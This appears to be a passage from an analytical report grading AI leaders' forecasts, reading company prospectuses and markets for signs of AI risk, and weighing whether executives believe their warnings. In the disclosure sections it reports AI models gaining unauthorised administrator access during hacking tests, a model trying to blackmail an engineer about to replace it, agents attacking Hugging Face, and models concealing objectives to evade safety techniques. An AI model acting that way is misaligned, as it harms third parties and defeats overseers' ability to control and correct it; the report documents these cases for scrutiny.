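Amodei has also changed what he says. In May 2026 he argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will concentrate on the other 10 percent and get far more done. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats this as a new narrative. In June Amodei said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Changing one's mind is fine, but a judge has to score each statement separately, because otherwise Amodei could be counted as right whether office jobs disappear or multiply.

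Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave a much shorter deadline. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest, AI "will" fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers. But he was talking about tasks, and a lawyer might keep her job even if AI did most of hers. McCrory finds that Claude doesn't yet handle all the tasks of any occupation on the Labor Department's list.

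Mark Zuckerberg predicted in January 2025 that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have AI that could act as "a sort of mid-level engineer". In July 2026 he admitted, as few executives do, that agents were progressing more slowly than he had expected. His timetable had been too fast, but agents had kept improving and by then were writing most of the code at Anthropic.

### Musk's successive dates

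For about a decade, Musk has been predicting that AI will surpass people. In 2017 he expected machines to outperform people at everything by around 2030 to 2040, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026). By July 2020 he thought AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, The Independent reported. In a later interview, he expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). When asked a month after that interview how long it would take to reach AGI, he answered "Next year," according to Gizmodo (2025).

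All the dates in 2025 passed without a system that was better than people in most fields. Taylor calls the April 2024 forecast "mostly false", but adds that the forecast is hard to grade because AI is so much better at some things than at others.

Musk then set new dates. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In an August post, included in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026), he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In September, he predicted that it would beat people in all fields by then, or by 2028 at the latest.

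The Free Press Journal describes Musk's timeline as one that keeps shrinking, while Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Both are right, because the Journal starts counting in 2017 and Marcus in 2024. In the five and a half years from July 2020 to January 2026, Musk's date moved back by about one and a half to two and a half years. If it had moved back by a year every year, his forecasts would contain no information. Instead, they suggest that something real is approaching but that he thinks it is much closer than it is.

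In November Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, so he was judging his own forecast. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was thinking of a mathematical proof and LeCun of driving, and each chose a test that favoured his own side. A bet on these forecasts would require the bettors to agree on a definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, says he has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on them and never had a reply.

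### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who was then working part-time at Google, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists than they can find. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Software now matches specialists at spotting many specific problems on a scan. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

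Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of his forecast about software, but not of his advice against training radiologists. A young doctor who followed that advice in 2016 would have finished training in another specialty just as radiologists became scarce.

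### Sceptics and panels

People who doubted AI have made equally bad forecasts. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models could answer such questions by the following year. Taylor concedes that she too underestimated AI. In 2023 she expected that AI in 2025 would still fail at a puzzle about repeated words, or at something similar that people find easy.

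The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of 2022 allows a stricter test, because its participants gave probabilities. One question asked whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this 2.3 percent and the specialists 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the Brier scores are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

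specialists: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both are much worse than Amodei's 0.42 on code. The Institute found that, across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and specialists had given 24.6 percent.

Some forecasters have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's review of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group had expected a top score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. Respondents to a separate survey expected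 88 percent by the end of the year, and the result was 81 percent.

Some of that shortfall may have come from flaws in the test, since even a precise resolution criterion can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had checks that rejected correct answers.

Marcus predicted well when he said that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of ten challenges he had put to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Taylor judges that AI could perhaps do one. Anthropic's Julian Schrittwieser, who expected faster progress, also did well. He predicted that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though only about half the time. Schrittwieser's prediction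 would still be wrong if it required models to do a day's work reliably.

### What AI can do and what follows from it

Hinton was more accurate about software than about hospitals. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast also got the technology mostly right and its social effects mostly wrong. It would be useful to know whether other forecasts show the same pattern, because the warnings about redundancy and influence depend on social effects.

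The forecasts about jobs fit the pattern. Amodei's prediction about code came true, but it took two or three times as long as he predicted. His prediction about unemployment has so far not begun to come true. Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists, but the number of training places has since increased. In early 2025 Brundage expected an AI incident that year to cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, and Taylor finds no strong sign of one.

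By contrast, forecasters underestimated AI revenue. The AI Futures Project predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. Survey respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Planned Obsolescence's preregistered forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "much too bearish about AI revenue".

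AI's social effects as a whole haven't lagged behind the forecasts. Businesses have bought AI faster than forecasters expected, but have replaced people with it more slowly than executives expected. This may be because most buyers give AI to their existing staff, which requires only a subscription, whereas replacing staff requires reorganising the firm.

This comparison covers only a few predictions, which people remember because they were bold. As Taylor says, people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI in the first place. The most important forecast, about office jobs, also has more than three years left.

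### Claims still open

Several of the predictions have deadlines in the next year or so. The table gives the latest date each speaker allowed. The statements by Altman, Anthropic and Guive Assadi, and Suleyman's 2025 statement, come from Taylor's list.

| Latest date | Speaker | Claim | Can anyone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Suleyman, 2025 | AI can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | Not as worded |
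| Early 2027 | Anthropic, 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and works alone for hours, days or even weeks | Mostly, with independent tests |
| July 2027 | McCrory, 2026 | AI hasn't noticeably raised American unemployment | Yes, if unemployment stays low |
| August 2027 | Suleyman, 2026 | AI fully automates most office tasks | Yes, with a survey of what workers do |
| September 2027 | Amodei, 2026 | A swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet | Only with a test in a sealed network |
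| End of 2027 | Musk, January 2026 | AI is smarter than any human | Not without a definition |
| End of 2027 | Musk, August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | Yes, since one clear failure would refute it |
| January 2029 | Altman, 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | Not without a definition |
| March 2029 | Amodei, 2025 | AI is as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | Mostly |
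| May 2030 | Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs go, and unemployment reaches 10–20% | Yes for unemployment |
| End of 2030 | Assadi, 2025 | Under a 30% chance that American unemployment stays above 10% for six months | Yes |
| 2031 | Musk, January 2026 | AI is smarter than all of humanity combined | Not without a definition |

Amodei's claim about the internet was conditional. Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running* (2026) reported that a swarm might have this ability in six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. By October, the Associated Press had dropped the condition from a story that Mint carried, making the claim sound like an unconditional forecast.

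Amodei gave a probability for one of these claims, saying in March 2025 that he had "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" that AI would reach the level of Nobel Prize winners within two to four years. At the midpoint of 75 percent, he will score 0.06 if this happens by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't. Assadi's forecast is a good model for the other claims. It concerns almost the same event as Amodei's warning about unemployment, but it has a threshold, a duration and a probability, and anyone will be able to check it against official statistics.

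### From office work to the fate of humanity

Predictions that came true late are a reason to push back a speaker's other dates. If AI keeps advancing at 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, something expected in two years will take about three. The AI Futures Project made this adjustment to its own scenario and moved the climb from fully automated programming to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. When it allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030. Governments could do a lot with the extra time, but the scenario would end the same way.

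This record of predictions matters most for redundancy and loss of influence. Both require firms and governments to reorganise around AI, and executives have tended to predict that step too early. It is reasonable to expect these changes later than Amodei or Suleyman says. Loss of control doesn't depend on anyone adopting AI. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came out of a test.

None of the predictions that have come due was about whether a very capable system would resist correction or whether people could stop it. The accuracy of the prediction about how much of Anthropic's code AI would write is therefore no evidence on either question. Redwood Research's post is about as critical of Amodei's forecasting as anything by a sceptic, but its author still puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20 percent.

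## What companies tell investors, and what market prices reveal

An executive who makes a bad prediction in an interview rarely suffers for it. Musk has given several dates for AI that outsmarts people, and little happened to him when they passed. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it proves false. A company that sells shares to the American public has to be more careful, because investors can sue over what it tells them. Investors also bet their own money on the future, so market prices might show whether they believe the warnings.

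### Why a prospectus differs from an interview

A prospectus describes a business to potential investors. In the United States, a company selling shares to the public for the first time files one with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as part of a form called an S-1. The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers claim compensation if the shares lose value and the filing contained a false statement about something important or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

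The filing must include risk factors, which are dangers to the business that investors should know about. Omitting a danger is legally riskier than listing it. If the danger later comes about, buyers have grounds to sue over the omission, but a company that listed it can tell a court that they knew. SpaceX, for example, told investors that it was pursuing a market worth $28.5 trillion, 93 percent of it in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists as a risk factor that its estimates of the market "may prove to be inaccurate."

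Investors expect companies to list many risks, so one more hardly deters them. A company would include many of these warnings whether the danger was large or tiny, so they are weak evidence of its size.

Statements about the past are more useful. American courts have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing something that had already happened as only a possibility. A company therefore has strong reasons to admit to incidents it knows about and not to invent any.

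### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, and quotes Jay Ritter, a specialist in share sales, as saying that such sprawling lists are common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. A long section doesn't show that a company's technology threatens humanity, since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words and few people think quantum computers pose such a threat. Anthropic's list also covers local opposition to data centres and the chance that governments will come to regard Claude as sentient.

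In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word the risk that a company might end civilisation. Anthropic's IPO filing refers to concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a lot of autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the filing attributes such concerns to people "both within our organization" and outside it. Hubinger, for example, had raised them the month before. This careful wording doesn't commit Anthropic to any view of how likely extinction is.

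The passages about Anthropic's own work are more informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong aims could spoil that research, put weaknesses into the next model, or work outside the company's controls. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

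If this is right, the most direct evidence about alignment will become less reliable as the models become more capable. Anthropic also claims in the filing that the models have already become better at getting around safety techniques, and it could be liable if that were false. But the filing is no better a guide than Amodei's essays to how far the problem will go, because that is a forecast.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In this respect, the incidents resemble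 the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents also did harm while pursuing an assigned task.

Press accounts differ on whether the filing's warning about blackmail covers existing models. Mills writes that Anthropic admits its own models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail, while IBTimes UK says the warning concerns future systems. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it.

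The prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident would be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover. An insurer can pay for a house fire because most of its other customers' houses don't burn down that year, but it can't cover a disaster that hits everyone at once. The warning is therefore about how large the harm could be and doesn't indicate how probable it is.

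In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes after a close reading that the filing understates the dangers of AI. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. His reading is compatible with the legal incentive to exaggerate risks. Lawyers want every danger listed, but a company that is selling shares doesn't want to dwell on the worst one.

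According to thezvi, the filing also presents recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In November, Amodei asked for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the law would bind every developer, and thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone. But investors who bought the shares were paying partly for the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit.

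### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX took over Musk's xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. The risk factors in its filing take up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to the Associated Press (via Mint). The AI risks that reporters picked out are mostly legal. In a version that Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters saw in April, SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's technology. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes "unvarnished disclosures" about the legal and regulatory risks of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

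Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in a filing. If that is correct, SpaceX did not go that far, despite Musk's own warnings. This doesn't show that he was insincere, because a prospectus mainly lists risks that could cost shareholders money and lead them to sue. Human extinction would leave no shareholders to sue, so a company has less legal reason to disclose it than a risk such as a country banning Grok, which would certainly cost shareholders money.

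### What other companies disclose

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined whether the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge risks from AI. They took the 100 largest by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model sorted the passages, and people checked its decisions.

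Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. This figure is an estimate because each company in the random group represents nine. The risks closest to the four readings of "left behind" were among the least often acknowledged.

| Reading | Closest risks in the study | How many of the 100 largest companies acknowledged them |
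|---|---|---|
| Unequal access and economic redundancy | Inequality and unemployment | 3 |
| Loss of influence | Loss of human agency | 4 |
| Loss of influence | Concentration of power | 0 |
| Loss of control | Dangerous capabilities | 4 |
| Loss of control | Misalignment | 2 |
| None of them, for comparison | Discrimination | 41 |

Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts think a risk is and how many companies acknowledge it. Even among the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. Discrimination already leads to lawsuits and fines, which probably explains much of the difference.

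The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed when Saeri's team chose the companies. Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries, a risk that none of the 100 largest companies had acknowledged. A company can also worry about a risk in private, so the silence of a supermarket chain or an oil producer is poor evidence that the danger is small.

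American companies' annual reports are subject to stricter rules than their websites. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot." The share that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024.

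This figure looks more reassuring than the one from *Unmitigated?*, but much of it comes from legal and competitive risks. These dominated the AI passages from 50 companies that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely. A company that warns of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI law counts in their figure, but would probably not count in Saeri's. They found no mention of people losing work to AI or of dangerous capabilities. Broad, standard phrases were common in every group of companies, though they didn't measure how common. The large technology firms tended to blame possible harm on other people's misuse.

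They also found that 26 percent of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7 percent did the reverse. Some of the 26 percent may face danger from competitors or hackers who use AI. Others have probably added a sentence about AI because other companies' lawyers did. So the number of companies that mention AI risk can rise quickly without new evidence that AI has become more dangerous.

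### What Anthropic's share price can and can't show

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, as Cybernews' *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* reports. On 20 November they were trading at $87.28, about 10 percent below that close. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* attributes the fall to doubts about whether AI spending will pay off soon enough, political obstacles to data centres, and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership.

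An investor might pay $83 for a share in a company even if she thought it could wipe out its own shareholders. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives, and there is a 10 percent chance that it won't. The price need not fall to $90, because she has to put her money somewhere, and government bonds, gold and cash would also be worthless to her if everyone died. The danger reduces the value of every investment in the same proportion, so it gives her no reason to prefer one to another. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic, noting that its shares and its bonds perform identically if AI kills everyone.

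Betting against the shares doesn't help an investor who fears human extinction either. She could borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price, but if extinction came, she wouldn't be alive to collect her winnings. Anthropic's share price would probably be about the same whether investors thought the chance of extinction was zero or 10 percent.

Share prices can reflect smaller disasters, because people survive those and still care about money. If investors expected a botnet like the one Amodei describes to bring lawsuits and a ban on Anthropic's products, they would pay less for the company. Share prices could also reflect the prospect of economic redundancy, which might make AI companies enormously profitable. Anthropic's prospectus implies a market of $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The company based this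 figure on the economic value of the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company as expecting economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused.

At $87.28, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the past year, so they clearly expected it to grow fast, but they didn't have to expect mass redundancy. Sales equal to 1 percent of that $40 trillion would be $400 billion a year, more than ten times the company's sales over the past year. Anthropic could reach that by making office workers more productive while nearly all of them kept their jobs.

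### What interest rates can show

Real interest rates, what lenders earn after inflation, should respond to the prospect of extinction in a way that share prices don't. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using them as a test in a 2023 essay, "AGI and the EMH" (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what investors know). Besides choosing between investments, a lender chooses whether to spend money now or later, and that decision depends on whether she expects to be alive.

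Suppose people expect AI to make them ten times richer in 15 years. They have little reason to save for a time when they will have plenty, and would rather borrow and enjoy some of the money now. If they expect AI to kill them, saving is pointless. In both cases people want to lend less and borrow more, so the real rate has to rise until lenders and borrowers match. In a simplified form,

r = ρ + θ × g + δ

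Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's preference for having things sooner, g is the yearly growth they expect in their spending, θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If ρ is 0.5 percent, θ is 1, g is 1.5 percent and δ is zero, r is 2 percent. If investors were instead sure of the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's faster AGI case, r would be about 18.5 percent.

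Someone who lends $100 for ten years at 2 percent interest gets back about $122. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that humanity will go extinct before then, she needs about $135 to make the loan equally attractive, which requires an interest rate of 3.1 percent. The table applies the same calculation to other beliefs, ignoring any effect of AI on economic growth.

| What lenders believe | Length of loan | Real rate they need |
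|---|---|---|
| No chance of extinction | Any | 2.0% |
| 10% chance within 30 years | 30 years | 2.4% |
| 10% chance within 10 years | 10 years | 3.1% |
| One-in-three chance within 30 years | 30 years | 3.4% |
| 50% chance within 10 years | 10 years | 9.3% |

The test would easily detect whether investors thought disaster was close and likely. It is much worse at detecting a 10 percent risk with no deadline, which is what the median researcher gave AI Impacts. Even if all that risk fell within 30 years, it would raise interest rates by only about 0.4 percentage points, and rates often move that much within a few months for ordinary reasons. A small chance of explosive growth is similarly hard to detect, because people still save for the more likely case that it doesn't happen.

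At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 percent. From this, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets weren't expecting AGI, friendly or deadly, in the next few decades. For most of 2025 the rate was around 2.5 percent. If fear of extinction explained the whole increase, investors would be putting the chance of extinction within 30 years at nearly one in four. Large government deficits and the Federal Reserve's smaller purchases of bonds are much more likely explanations. The Treasury publishes the rate every working day, so anyone can repeat the test, but a change of about a point will always have several possible causes.

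Looking at how rates move when AI news comes out avoids some of this trouble. In "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. The test predicts that they would have risen if each release had made people expect explosive growth or extinction sooner. One explanation they consider is that investors came to think extreme outcomes were less likely. But a release can also disappoint people who had expected a better model, and there were few releases to study.

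The theory behind the test has some support. Chow and his co-authors report that long-term real rates have tended to be higher in countries where people expected faster growth. The economist Joel Slemrod found in 1990 that people saved less in countries where more of them thought a world war was likely. But Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West looked at American data going back to 1890 and did not find that safe real rates were higher when productivity grew faster, so the effect of growth on rates may be weaker than the formula implies.

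Fear of losing work to AI could instead push real interest rates down. The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but an accountant who expects AI to take her job has reason to save more while she still has a salary. If enough people did this, real rates could stay low even if investors expected a huge upheaval. High rates also wouldn't show whether investors expected a wonderful future or a fatal one, because both expectations raise rates.

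A few well-informed people also can't easily correct the price. Someone convinced that the world will end by 2036 could borrow heavily and spend the money, but banks limit how much they will lend her. A fund could bet that interest rates will rise, but it profits only if other investors change their minds in time for it to collect. Investors can also miss dangers that are already public. On 19 February 2020, when Covid had spread to more than 20 countries, the main American share index closed at a record high. It lost about a third of its value over the next five weeks.

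## Motives and conduct: do the speakers act as if they believed it?

Amodei and Altman make decisions that cost or earn their companies a great deal of money, and those decisions are better evidence of what they believe than an essay or a post. Bond prices can't show what either man privately believes.

### Who gains from alarm

Andrew Ng told the NDTV World Summit in October 2026 that businesses have "strong incentives" to hype fears of AI. He said alarm is "great PR", because people talk about a company that says its product could end the world, and that it persuades investors the product must be very powerful. He said it also helps companies that have spent billions on their models win rules against rivals who give models away. NDTV Profit reports that Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, called the warnings "cheap" and "made up" on the same day. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises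 the United Nations, thought some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of share sales.

Anthropic has a further motive for its warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large companies as customers, presumably because businesses such as banks want a supplier that is careful about risk. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement" for the same reason.

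The share sales can explain why company heads were so vocal about AI's dangers in the autumn of 2026, but not why they first raised them. Altman wrote about human extinction before OpenAI existed. Amodei was working at Google in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, when he and several colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents.

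Warning of danger also carries business risks. A chief executive who calls his product dangerous invites regulators to restrict it, and if it later does harm, the victims' lawyers can quote him as evidence that he knew. He may also frighten the public. Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would-be investors about AI backlash* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic planned to list public hostility as a key risk to its business. He may lose staff too, and Anthropic describes the competition for them as exceptionally intense. Warnings do attract some recruits, though. According to *The State of AI*, the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety but resigned a few months later because he was afraid of what it was building.

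The speakers have incentives both for and against issuing warnings, and nobody has measured which are stronger. The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Ng founded a company that teaches people to use AI, and Huang sold AI chips. If a warning from Amodei is suspect because it might help his business, reassurance from Huang is suspect for the same reason.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

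Listeners can learn something from cheap talk if the speaker wants nearly the same thing as they do, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). Suppose an executive knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, where all values are equally likely, and wants the public to be 10 points more worried than the facts justify. The public knows about this bias and won't believe an exact number. It can learn at most whether the danger is above or below 30. People guess 15 when he says "low" and 65 when he says "high". If the true figure is 20, he wants them to guess 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he honestly says "low".

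If a speaker wants people to be 25 points too worried, he will say "high" whatever he knows, so they learn nothing from his answer. The same is true in reverse for a speaker who wants people to worry too little.

Michael Spence had already described a way around this problem in "Job Market Signaling" (1973). In his model, employers can't tell which applicants are able, but able applicants find it easier to get a degree. Even if the degree teaches nothing useful, employers can use it to identify them, as long as other people would find it too hard to be worth the higher pay. The signal depends on this difference in difficulty, so an act that is equally hard for everyone and brings everyone the same reward can't be used to tell people apart.

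The odds formula for testing whether a warning is true can also test whether the speaker believes it. The ratio then compares how likely an act is from a believer, who thinks the danger is real, with how likely it is from a promoter, who warns only for gain.

The percentages in this table are invented, and the listener starts with even odds.

| What the speaker does | Chance if a believer | Chance if a promoter | Ratio | Probability of belief afterwards |
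|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| Makes a costly sacrifice | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| Makes the same sacrifice when lawyers also advise it | 50% | 25% | 2 | 67% |
| Declines to make the sacrifice | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 34% |

If believers and promoters are equally likely to give a warning, the warning is not evidence that the speaker believes it, however eloquent it is. If a believer is ten times as likely as a promoter to take some action, seeing a speaker take it moves even odds of belief to ten to one, or about 91 percent. But the action is much weaker evidence if it would also have protected a promoter from a lawsuit, so assessing each action requires considering what else could explain it.

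Real people are messier than the table. An executive might sincerely put the risk at 5 percent and say 20 because it sounds better.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested, or became theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

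Noahpinion's *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* gives an idea of what he gave up, with an estimate that people hired in 2026 would each hold $10 million to $20 million if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion. At the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, the range would be $7.5 million to $15 million. Much of it would presumably have taken years to vest, so two more months would have earned him only a first instalment.

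Other explanations are possible. His post had more than 115 million views within a day, and he may have wanted the attention. A researcher with his experience can also easily find another well-paid job. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, but he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", which was unlikely to raise the value of those shares. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which someone who only wanted attention would be unlikely to volunteer. A promoter would have been far less likely than a sincere believer to do all this, and it is the clearest example of anyone in the industry making a personal sacrifice that suggests they believe the warnings.

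It signals what Coxon believes, however, and most people want to know what Amodei and Altman believe. He offers testimony on that too. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him as writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries a Turkish translation of his thread, in which he claims that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in public to sound reasonable but admit their fears in private. If that is true, Ng has it backwards and the public warnings are milder than what the speakers think. Coxon worked at both companies and could have heard such conversations, but he names nobody.

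Two of his former colleagues largely agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger called him correct, and Samrat X and Sharma quote Amodei as agreeing with him "much more than I disagree". Agreeing carried little risk for Amodei as chief executive, but more for Hubinger, who told the public that his own employer had no plan for superintelligence.

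Thousands of other employees stayed, but that is very weak evidence that they don't believe the warnings. Suppose one believer in 100 would resign and one non-believer in 1,000. If an employee is initially as likely to believe the warnings as not, resigning raises the probability of belief to 91 percent, while staying lowers it only to 49.8 percent, because nearly everyone stays either way. Money alone is enough reason to stay. Andrew Benson, who runs a firm that tracks private companies' shares, told CNN that people were discouraged from leaving Anthropic because they knew what it would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*.

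Anthropic reportedly tries to test whether job candidates would put safety ahead of money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that interviewers ask them how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety's sake and its shares fell to zero. Almost any candidate can guess the right answer, and giving it commits them to nothing, so this too is weak evidence of what they believe.

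### Pauses and delays

Companies have also slowed their own work, and they give safety as the reason.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the practice tasks it trains models on, April 2026 | About a month | Faulty tasks produce worse products |
| Anthropic | Training on its riskier practice tasks, summer 2026 | Several weeks, longer for some | Its models had just broken into other organisations' systems |
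| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, summer 2026 | Two weeks | Its agents had just attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | No new date given | Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions |
| Meta | Launch of Muse | "Months" | The model may not have been ready |

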